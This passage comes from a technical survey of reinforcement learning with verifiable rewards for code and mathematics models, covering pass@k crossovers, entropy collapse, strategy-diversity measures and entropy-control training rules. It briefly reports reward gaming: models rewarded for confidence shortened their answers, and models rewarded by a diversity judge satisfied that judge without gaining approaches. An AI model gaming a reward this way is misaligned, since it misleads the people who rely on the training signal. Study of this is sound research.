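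The two measures can also move in opposite directions within one run. In a mathematics experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. A histogram of success rates for another model shows how this can happen. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1 and fewer had a low one, but more also had a rate of exactly 0. The average rose even though the trained model no longer solved some problems that the base model had occasionally solved.

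The effect also appears outside RLVR. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their "instruct" versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give one good answer. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Base had a much lower pass@1 than its instruct version but overtook it as k grew. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, all the base models tested, including two Llama models, matched or overtook their instruct versions at large k. On LiveCodeBench, only the DeepSeek base model did. Instruction training mixes several methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it shows that ranking models by pass@1 can mislead someone who plans to use search. When the researchers discarded programs that failed each problem's few public tests, the base models almost always exceeded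 the pass@1 of the instruct versions.

Lower average entropy explains only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising the temperature flattens every token's distribution alike, so it can restore average entropy without restoring the choices that once led to other solutions. A loss of strategies could therefore still explain the rest of the crossover.

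### How large is the loss?

Many published crossings are less certain than they look on a graph. Scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, computed the difference between the trained and base models' scores on each problem and drew a 95% confidence band around the whole difference curve. A crossing counted only if the band lay entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

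Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, met this standard, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. It was one of four models in the test that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. All four appeared to cross, between k = 25 and k = 74, but the data did not support the other three crossings even before the correction. Those crossings may still be real, since Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem would detect the small loss in one of these comparisons only about a fifth of the time.

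The token limit can create or hide a crossing, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and the trained model in 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but without statistical support, and at 32,000 the crossing was well supported. On the code benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two trained models improved pass@1 at a limit of 8,000 tokens and showed no supported crossing. At 2,000 tokens, both scored below the base model at every k up to 64.

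Yang's cleanest comparison used 1,060 competition mathematics problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training set, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 128 samples per problem.

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
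| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

The crossover therefore occurs in some models but not all, and in these cases the loss at k = 128 is much smaller than the gain at k = 1. Yang also trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

The effect of training varies sharply between problems, which the average loss obscures. The base model of ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other zero times. In Yang's analysis, 2% to 3% of the problems that a base model could solve dropped to zero successes, and these account for the whole deficit at large k. On these problems, the trained models finished their answers normally, without running out of tokens, but kept returning the same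 wrong result, often the base model's own most common mistake. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model, the trained models failed to recover on most of these problems.

### Does the training add new ability?

The crossover has led to a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it quicker to find what it could already write. The useful test is whether a solution turns up within a realistic number of samples, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model could in principle write any program given enough attempts. With 256 attempts, a model has a 92% chance of solving a problem at least once if its success rate per attempt is 1%, but only a 2.5% chance if the rate is 0.01%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a criterion of this kind,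 under which the boundary has moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of samples.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not expand the range of problems a model can solve. On AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved, and they report a similar trend in code. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers each. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise finds that the usual RLVR recipe mostly preserves the base model's coverage of solutions, both in mathematics and in other domains.

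Critics reply that the training was too short or the tasks too familiar. ProRL-1.5B, a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning, tests the first objection. It had the largest gain at k = 1 in Yang's comparison but still lost to its base model at k = 128, so longer training did not remove the crossover on competition mathematics. Yet the boundary did move outward for many individual problems. Among problems that a base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, those the trained model still solved had their success rates rise by a median factor of two to seven, depending on the model.

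Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, also found that each stage of training made some problems solvable and others unsolvable. They gave a base model, a fine-tuned version and a version with further reinforcement learning 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate on a problem would fail all 640 attempts 53% of the time.

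*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a controlled study from 2025, offers a way to reconcile the results. It found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence, neither too easy nor too hard. Standard mathematics and coding benchmarks don't meet the first condition because pretraining covers them heavily.

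The second condition arises because GRPO needs groups with both passes and failures. A policy that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts produces a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that standard RLVR learns nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning.

Training on solutions from another source avoids this restriction. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate the answers of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, also stayed ahead at every k up to 4,096 in Yang's experiments with a single base model. The narrowing is thus a particular risk when a model learns only from its own samples, not an inevitable result of further training.

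### When lower entropy does no harm

Some loss of entropy comes from learning the correct answer. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over one correct answer and seven wrong ones, its entropy is 2.08 nats. Once it always gives the correct answer, its entropy is zero, but it has lost no useful variety, and its pass@k is 1 for every k.

Deng and colleagues found signs of this in mathematics training. During the early period of rapid improvement, entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones, and it fell faster. The tokens whose entropy fell most were unrelated to the task, such as "flirt", "whim" and "@SuppressWarnings", while digits, operators and terms such as "sqrt" became more frequent. Garbled or repetitive text, badly formatted answers and unwanted switches between languages became rarer.

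Deng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that penalties on wrong answers drive the early fall in entropy. That seems to contradict the experiments of Jin, Gao and colleagues, in which training on positive advantages alone nearly eliminated entropy and training on negative ones preserved it. But Deng and colleagues recorded where entropy fell, not which updates caused it, and an update on a correct answer can also change the distributions in wrong answers.

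Their second experiment shows the risk of treating high entropy as a goal. They changed the advantages to favour answers that were either likely or unlikely under the policy. Favouring unlikely answers produced much higher entropy, but much of the increase was evidently noise, since accuracy was lower and about 7% of the resulting answers had quality problems, compared with about 3% when training favoured likely ones.

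Harmless and harmful losses of diversity can occur in the same model. Deng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of final answers and did not improve pass@k over the fine-tuned starting model. Token entropy can't distinguish losing garbled text from losing a second correct algorithm, so showing harm requires evidence from pass@k, retraining or a direct count of strategies.

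### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

If lower entropy were a reliable sign of learning, one could reward it directly and do without tests. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tried this on 6,753 programming problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared GRPO with test-based rewards against four rewards based only on the model's confidence, including one for low token entropy and one for a large gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

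Rewarding confidence helped at first. With the token-entropy reward, the average success rate on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. This fits the view that sharpening a policy helps when its favoured answers are mostly right. But all four confidence-based runs then stalled or declined, and the one that rewarded distributions far from uniform had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

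Writing less was an easier way for the models to become certain. Their answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while GRPO's remained at about 5,300. One entropy measure, based on the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, but only to 0.92 under GRPO. Repetition increased, and words associated with explicit reasoning became less common.

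Extra samples did not make up the difference. At step 80, with longer answers allowed, GRPO solved 17.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one sample and 30.8% with eight. The best confidence-based run solved 14.7% and 26.9%. Since answer length and entropy collapsed together, the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from lost variety alone. Jin, Zhao and colleagues also tried confidence-based training as preparation for GRPO and found no significant improvement over using GRPO from the start.

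## Why do many code samples turn out to be the same solution?

Two programs can differ in almost every token and still use the same algorithm. One might store elements in a set called `seen` inside a `for` loop, while the other calls the set `visited` and uses a `while` loop. If the algorithm is wrong, both fail. Drawing many samples helps most when the samples differ in strategy, but a policy's entropy also includes variety in wording.

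### Splitting the entropy

If the text of a program determines its strategy, the entropy of the policy's programs is the sum of two parts:

H(program) = H(strategy) + H(program given strategy)

The first part is the uncertainty about which strategy the policy will use. The second is the average uncertainty that remains about the text once the strategy is known. Three simple policies, each with equally likely outcomes, show how the parts can vary (in nats):

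| Policy | Strategy | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm, 16 wordings | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Four algorithms, one wording each | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Four algorithms, four wordings each | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

The first policy has twice the entropy of the second, but it produces only one algorithm. The first and third have the same entropy, so they look identical on a training chart of entropy. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for not using entropy to measure the diversity of programs. How much entropy is attributed to wording and how much to strategy also depends on how finely one defines a strategy. If breadth-first and depth-first search count as two strategies, some of the entropy attributed to wording is counted as strategy instead.

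*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in mathematics, variety in wording and variety in approach can move in opposite directions. A language model grouped correct solutions by approach. Sixteen correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B covered 2.30 approaches on average before training and 1.79 after GRPO. Pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems still rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, so losing approaches did not reduce the number of problems solved with 32 samples. Training that rewarded differences in text made the wording more varied, but 80.6% of the increase came from pairs of solutions with the same approach, and coverage fell to 1.52 approaches.

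### Why independent samples repeat a strategy

In repeated sampling, nothing steers a new answer away from the earlier ones, so the samples mostly repeat the policy's most likely strategies. If a policy uses a strategy 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 samples will use it.

The model often chooses a strategy early, as with `seen` in the duplicate-finding function, and later tokens follow from that choice. Experiments on opening tokens support this, though only indirectly. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that most answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Answers that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were longer, even when the experimenters forced the opening word. The opening word therefore affects the length of an answer, but this does not show that it affects the strategy. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026)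 cites earlier work that continued an answer from each of the most probable first tokens and found lines of reasoning that the single most likely continuation missed.

Wang and colleagues tested how much a program's success depends on the idea behind it. GPT-4o-mini wrote five ideas in ordinary language for each of 75 LiveCodeBench problems, then 25 programs for each idea. The success rates for individual ideas were closer to 0% or 100% than the success rates for whole problems. Splitting an average into parts tends to spread the values anyway, but the size of the shift suggests that writing more programs from the same idea seldom changes the outcome.

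A model's preference for one solution may develop over many steps of reasoning instead of being settled entirely by an early token. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models logic puzzles whose valid solutions were all known. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common one would make up about 26% of valid answers if a model chose at random, but its actual share was 28 to 47 percentage points higher. A search that first fills the position with the fewest remaining options often predicted which solution a model would favour. Reversing the order in which the puzzle listed its values also shifted many answers to a different solution.

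The models were still able to find the rarer solutions. In the three main models, the least common of six solutions made up only 4% to 10% of answers, but when extra facts ruled out the other five, the models found it 95% to 100% of the time. Any two of the models also favoured the same solution on 63% to 91% of these puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance, so switching models may bring less variety than one would expect.

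### What a higher temperature adds

Raising the sampling temperature adds randomness at every token of a program, but only a few tokens determine the strategy. Many others could be replaced without changing what the program does, so most of the added variety is in wording. The extra randomness also causes errors to accumulate at positions where only one token is correct.

Suppose a policy picks strategy A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05, then writes 200 tokens that must all be correct. At each position, the correct token has probability 0.999, and ten wrong tokens share the rest equally.

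| | τ = 1 | τ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program uses B | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| All 200 tokens are correct | 82% | 40% |
| Program uses B and has no errors | 4.1% | 3.1% |

The higher temperature makes the rare strategy more common but reduces the number of working programs that use it. Real programs can still work with some unusual tokens, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of temperature by drawing 100 programs for each of 50 introductory programming problems from a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.4. As the temperature rose to 1.0, pass@1 fell and pass@10 rose, but above 1.0 both fell. The number of algorithms among the correct programs rose gradually with temperature, although on problems from the contest site Codeforces it dropped at 1.4. Raising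 the temperature can therefore uncover some new strategies, but a growing share of the programs is incorrect.

A similar trade-off appears after reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on short Python problems. Raising the trained model's temperature from 1 to 2 increased pass@100 from 90.0% to 92.4% but lowered pass@1. On the logic puzzles, Hou and Tang got more variety by shuffling the puzzle's presentation or the search order than by raising the temperature. Shuffling raised their measure of how evenly valid answers cover the possible solutions by 11 to 49 percentage points.

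### Measuring strategy diversity

One way to measure strategy diversity is to compare programs in pairs. Wang and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini two programs, each with a summary of its idea, and ask whether the ideas are the same. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (number of similar pairs / number of all pairs)

The paper's formula for D gives the probability that two programs picked at random use different strategies, although its text describes D as the probability that they are similar. Suppose that, of five programs, three use a set, one sorts the list and one compares every pair of elements. The three programs that use a set form three similar pairs out of ten, so D = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. D is 0 when every program uses the same idea and 1 when no two do. Across the models and search methods in the study, a higher D went with a larger gain from extra samples.

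Another approach is to group the programs and count the groups. Lee, Chon and colleagues pick a program, have a language model find all the others that use the same algorithm, set that group aside and repeat. DA@K is the expected number of distinct algorithms among K programs drawn from the pool:

DA@K = Σ_m [1 − C(N − s_m, K) / C(N, K)]

N is the number of programs in the pool, and s_m is the size of group m. Each term is the chance that a draw of K programs includes at least one from that group. For the five programs above, DA@2 is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. This equals 1 + D because the second program adds an algorithm exactly when its algorithm differs from the first program's.

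The effective number of algorithms, EA, also accounts for how evenly the pool is divided:

EA = exp(−Σ_m p_m · ln p_m)

Here p_m is the share of programs in group m, so EA is the exponential of the strategy entropy in the sample. For the five programs it is 2.59, a little less than 3 because the groups are unequal. The measures give these values for different pools of 20 programs:

| Group sizes | Distinct algorithms | D | DA@5 | EA |
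|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 19, 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 10, 10 | 2 | 0.53 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0.79 | 3.23 | 4 |

Counting the distinct algorithms gives the same result for the second and third pools, although a user would rarely see the second algorithm in the second pool. D, however, barely rises once there are many ideas. In a large pool, it is 0.90 for ten equally common ideas and 0.95 for twenty. Wang and colleagues also include failed programs when they calculate D, so a model that wrote forty different wrong ideas would score 1.

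Lee, Chon and colleagues avoid this by counting only correct programs, but that makes the measures unreliable on hard problems. On the most difficult AtCoder problems, three of their models had a pass@10 below 1%, and their EA was exactly 1 mostly because there were so few correct programs. The groups can also depend on which program comes first, because the judge may match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

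All these scores depend on the judge. Lee, Chon and colleagues give the example of counting the possible three-digit passwords with digits from 1 to N. One program computes N³, while the other generates every password and counts them. Their judge, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, classified these as the same approach because both count combinations. Human raters who reviewed the judge's decisions also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.58 for moderately different texts and 0.25 for very different ones. In mathematics, Lee, Kim and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-5.2, which matched human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Even a useful judge can be a poor training target. When the same team rewarded models according to a different judge, the models learned to satisfy that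 judge without using more approaches.

Plagiarism detection software can compare programs using fewer resources. JPlag, which was built to catch copied student programs, compares the structure of code and largely ignores variable names, comments and formatting. Le Bronnec and colleagues define diversity as 1 minus the average JPlag similarity over all pairs of samples. In one of their examples, two functions that find the largest value in a mixed list differ mainly in variable names. Their JPlag similarity is 1.00, although their word overlap is only 0.45.

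JPlag is limited because it measures implementation, which doesn't always match strategy. Another pair in the same paper scores 0.68 because one function keeps a running maximum in a loop and the other first collects the numbers in a list. Both scan for the largest number, so many programmers would call them the same algorithm. Conversely, two programs with a similar structure can do different things.

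### Does training remove algorithms or only ways of writing them?

Le Bronnec and colleagues compared three models before and after RLVR that rewarded only correctness, using a total of 2,745 prompts. Implementations became modestly less varied after training. JPlag diversity fell in 57% of the comparisons and rose in 36%, with an average decline of 0.046.

*MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a different result when it counted the algorithms in correct programs for 95 LiveCodeBench problems. GRPO raised DA@20 from 1.63 to 1.73 for one eight-billion-parameter model and barely changed it for another, from 1.64 to 1.63. The study covers few models and uses a small judge. It also includes only problems that every compared method could solve, so it would miss problems whose only working strategy had disappeared. Direct evidence that reinforcement learning removes whole strategies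 is therefore stronger in mathematics than in code.

Lee, Chon and colleagues found more evidence that models use fewer algorithms than people do. In 25 correct programs for introductory AtCoder problems, they found about three algorithms when people wrote the programs and about two when models did. GPT-4o had the highest pass@10 on these problems, 93.7%, but the lowest EA, 1.22, compared with 2.08 for people.

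### DivAlgo

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) makes this comparison on a larger scale. Its benchmark has 7,623 competitive-programming problems, each with a pool of correct human solutions in C++ and two reference solutions chosen to be as different as possible. A language model labels each reference solution using a fixed set of categories, made up of 13 programming paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. For example, one solution to a problem might simulate the process with an array, while another uses bitmasks, binary lifting and a two-dimensional table.

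The study tested 24 models on 1,000 of the problems, drawing 50 independent programs per problem. It measured variety with the Vendi score, which resembles EA but uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups. The score ranges from 1, if all programs are identical, to the number of programs, if they are completely dissimilar. Human solutions scored 14.27, and the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.84.

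The human score of 14 probably reflects more than differences in algorithm. The typical human pool had only 25 programs, and Lee, Chon and colleagues found roughly three algorithms among 25 human solutions. They studied different problems, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The similarities used to compute the score come from a trained embedding model, which turns each program into a list of numbers, and different authors' coding habits may affect those numbers. The Vendi score also tends to grow with the number of programs, so the comparison favours whichever side has more correct ones.

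Prompting for variety worked better than raising the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 point to the Vendi score, and raising it further to 1.2 added another 0.5. Asking for five solutions in one reply, a method called verbalized sampling, added 0.38 to 4.13 points, depending on the model. Iterative generation, which shows the model its earlier solutions and asks for a different one, added 0.98 to 6.22. On 412 problems with at least 25 correct human programs and 25 correct model programs, Gemma-4-31B with iterative generation reached 70.5% of the human score at equal sample size. Pooling independent samples from all 24 models scored 6.69, lower than the 8.83 this one model reached with iterative generation.

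A separate test used the ontology labels. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan checked whether ten programs together matched both human reference solutions. They also tried giving the model the labels of the two targets. These are the shares of problems on which Gemma-4-31B, or ten other human programs, covered both:

| References differ in | Independent samples | Iterative generation | Given target labels | Other human programs |
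|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 28.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Technique, same paradigm | 21.8% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure only | 10.0% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

Iterative generation more than doubled the coverage of different paradigms, even though the model was not told what to look for. The model could therefore produce at least some of the strategies that independent sampling had missed. The gap to human programs was largest where the reference solutions differed only in data structure (23.3% against 79.6%). A missing alternative may also matter least there, since both solutions use the same paradigm and technique. The test gives no credit for a valid third approach, so it can understate the variety of both models and people.

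Other strategies were harder to elicit. When Jangra and Muresan asked for a paradigm that the model did not normally use, the match with that paradigm rose from 15.4% to only 34.7%. Recovery had looked much easier in the logic puzzles, where the extra facts simplified the task by ruling out every other answer. A model told to use an unfamiliar algorithm still has to implement it. Iterative generation also did not help the weaker Phi-4 on problems with different paradigms, where coverage stayed at 24.8%. Lee, Kim and colleagues found a similar limit in mathematics, where training a model to seek several approaches improved its accuracy mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives correctly.

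## Can a changed training rule prevent the collapse?

Many proposed remedies keep GRPO's cycle of sampling, testing and updating, and change only the rule for turning scored rollouts into an update. Some of these rules are meant to keep token entropy from falling. Others base each rollout's credit on what it adds to its group, so a tenth copy of a working program gets less credit than a first success.

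### A bonus for entropy

The standard way to hold entropy up is to add it to the objective, with a weight β:

mean reward + β · H

For a single choice among tokens, the best policy under this objective gives each token a probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward that follows from choosing it. Suppose that two tokens out of 128,000 lead to a correct program and the rest lead to failure. With β at 0.05, the two correct tokens share 99.99% of the probability. With β at 0.1, they share only 26%, and the rest is spread over the 127,998 wrong tokens, each of which is very unlikely. The bonus rewards variety whether it comes from a second algorithm or a typing error, so doubling β can make a working policy fail most of the time.

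Real runs are similarly sensitive. Of the four weights Cui and colleagues tried, 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, 0.005 kept it level, and 0.01 made it explode. But accuracy at 0.005 was no better than that of other baselines. When Xu and colleagues used 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and answers became much longer. Petrenko and colleagues add that a fixed weight can't adapt as the pressure on entropy changes during training, and that calculating entropy exactly requires keeping the logits of the whole vocabulary in memory.

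The bonus did not help with code either. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with and without the bonus. With it, pass@1 was 74.3% rather than 75.1%, and pass@100 was 87.6% rather than 90.5%.

### A wider upper clip

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more in each round of updates. After ten rounds of the maximum increase, a token that started with a probability of 0.01 could reach 0.118 instead of 0.062. In the experiments of Jin, Gao and colleagues, raising the upper limit was enough to prevent the collapse.

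However, the wider range does nothing to stop entropy from rising too far. Cui and colleagues found that it raised entropy and improved accuracy early in training, but training then became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and declined.

The wider clip can also destabilize training on agent tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, Petrenko and colleagues found that DAPO, which uses the wider clip, kept considerably more entropy than GRPO, but entropy rose uncontrollably in some runs, including some with Qwen3-32B. This result doesn't show that the wider clip lowers agent scores.

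### Restraining a few tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both by Cui and colleagues, act only on the tokens that put the most downward pressure on entropy. For each token in a batch, the trainer computes

c = (ln p − batch mean of ln p) · (A − batch mean of A)

where p is the token's probability and A its advantage. Clip-Cov takes the tokens with c between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random (0.02% of the batch) and removes them from the update. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by c and penalizes the top 0.2% for moving away from the policy that wrote the rollouts, or the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

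At the level of entropy where the average log-probability is −0.3, these rules mainly stop training from suppressing rare tokens that happened to appear in failed answers, although Cui and colleagues introduce them as a restraint on likely tokens with high advantages. For example, if two of eight rollouts pass, a token with probability 0.99 in a passing program has c = 0.29 × 1.73 = 0.50, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select. A token with probability 0.001 in a failing program has c = (−6.6) × (−0.58) = 3.8.

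In the team's mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.6% over seven benchmarks when trained with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2% respectively. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as the level where it plateaued under GRPO.

### Steering by the measured entropy

Petrenko and colleagues measure entropy in the first iteration and then adjust their training rules to keep it near that value. ADAPO does this by changing the upper ε in DAPO's clip. The trainer multiplies ε by 1.05 when entropy is below its initial value and by 0.95 when it is above, keeping ε between 0.2 and 0.32.

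REPO changes the advantage instead:

A_new = A − β · L

L is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability in that context, so it is negative for unlikely tokens. In REPO-R, the version the team tested, β equals ζ · |A|. The trainer doubles ζ when entropy is too low, halves it when entropy is too high, and can make it negative to push entropy down. With ζ at 0.05 and L at −4, an unlikely token's advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.08 in a passing program, and its penalty shrinks from −0.58 to −0.46 in a failing one. A second version, REPO-D, is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus but saves memory because it needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

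On AppWorld and AIME, REPO-R scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO scored higher than DAPO. Entropy stayed steady in both cases, but plain RLOO still had the best overall result.

OPEFO, by Xu and colleagues, has no target level and tries to make the net change in each batch zero. The trainer estimates each token's effect on entropy and adds up the increases, I, and the decreases, D. It then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

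λ = (D − I) / (D + I)

If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5. The balance is only as accurate as the estimates, which use the inexact (1 − p)² weighting discussed earlier.

OPEFO averaged 52.4% over six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. But OPEFO makes a single update per batch at a higher learning rate, and GRPO scored 50.1% with those same settings. The fair estimate of OPEFO's gain is therefore 2.3 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.8 points with Qwen3-4B. The team's test of OPEFO's components obscures this because it lists single-update GRPO at 45.5%, which is the score of ordinary GRPO. A fixed λ of 0.001 scored 49.8%, which is no improvement over the correct figure of 50.1%. The team also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the test benchmarks, which inflates all the results.

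### Controlling the whole curve

Varying the entropy target during training may work better than holding it constant. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) schedule entropy like a learning rate. Their method, Entrocraft, sets a target range for each stage of training. The trainer discards the rollouts with positive advantages if entropy is below the range, and those with negative advantages if it is above. Otherwise it keeps them all.

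With a fixed entropy target of 0.5 nats, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. The team thinks this happened because most rollouts pass late in training, so the steps meant to raise entropy rely on very few failures. A target range that fell linearly from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 nats kept training stable and gave the best results. On three mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 47.2% under GRPO to about 53%, and pass@32 from 74.0% to 78.2%. The abstract reports a 50% increase in pass@32 on AIME 2025, but the largest relative gain on AIME in the main results is 20%, from 33.3% to 40.0%.

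Entrocraft kept its advantage over GRPO in longer runs. Between 100,000 and 400,000 training samples, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 13.1% to 16.2%, while GRPO's fell from 9.9% to 9.4%.

Chen and colleagues control how entropy changes by adjusting the clipping limits during training. They give unlikely tokens a wider range than likely ones. One of their schedules widens the upper range in the first half of training to raise entropy, then widens the lower range in the second half to reduce it. Another switches between these two adjustments whenever entropy crosses a moving boundary.

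### Where the results conflict

Three teams compared some of the same rules with GRPO on mathematics. The table gives each rule's difference from GRPO in percentage points. "Accuracy" is an average over each team's own benchmarks. Xu and colleagues measured pass@32 on AIME 2024, while Li and colleagues averaged it over three benchmarks.

| | Cui and colleagues, 7B, accuracy | Cui and colleagues, 32B, accuracy | Xu and colleagues, 7B, accuracy | Xu and colleagues, 7B, pass@32 | Li and colleagues, 4B, accuracy | Li and colleagues, 4B, pass@32 |
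|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | – | – | +2.3 | −9.7 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| Wider upper clip | +0.2 | +1.4 | +4.3 | −2.1 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Clip-Cov | +1.8 | +4.5 | +5.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| KL-Cov | +2.0 | +6.4 | +5.0 | +0.3 | – | – |

Accuracy usually rose, though sometimes by very little. Pass@32, which extra exploration ought to help most, fell in five of the seven comparisons. These rules can therefore raise entropy without widening the range of problems that the model solves. The worst figure, −9.7 for the entropy bonus, may be unreliable, because the same study reports that pass@k for the bonus fell from 46.9% at k = 8 to 43.9% at k = 16. Within a single set of samples, extra attempts can't lower pass@k.

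The single-update run of Xu and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the idea that entropy limits performance. Its entropy collapsed, yet it scored 50.1%, slightly above the 49.8% of the run with the wider clip. Its pass@32 on AIME 2024 was also higher, at 61.3% against 57.7%.

### Credit for the first success

The other family of rules starts from what a user of repeated sampling wants, which is at least one passing program in a set. Pass@k training makes that the reward. In the version that Le Bronnec and colleagues call Pass@k-RLVR, a group earns 1 if any of its rollouts passes, and each rollout's advantage is the group's reward minus what the group would have earned without it:

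A_i = max of all rewards − max of the other rewards

A lone success gets an advantage of 1. If two rollouts pass, each gets 0, because the group would have succeeded without it. A refinement called PKPO samples a larger group and averages this advantage over all subsets of size k. With eight rollouts and k = 4, there are 70 subsets. A lone success belongs to 35 of them, so its advantage is 35/70 = 0.5. If two rollouts pass, each is the only success in 20 subsets, so each gets 20/70 ≈ 0.29.

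Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar rule by another route. They argue that training should raise the logarithm of the pass probability p, not p itself. The logarithm can be written as a series:

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k samples all fail, so raising ln p means raising every pass@k at once, with weight 1/k. Ordinary training on mean reward keeps only the first term. Their method, MaxRL, follows the first N − 1 terms when it has N rollouts, and it needs only one change to the advantage, which is to divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

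A_i = (r_i − mean) / mean

The table shows the advantage of a passing rollout in a group of eight. The PKPO column leaves out the final centring step.

| Passes in the group | Reward minus mean | GRPO | MaxRL | PKPO, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 7.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0 |

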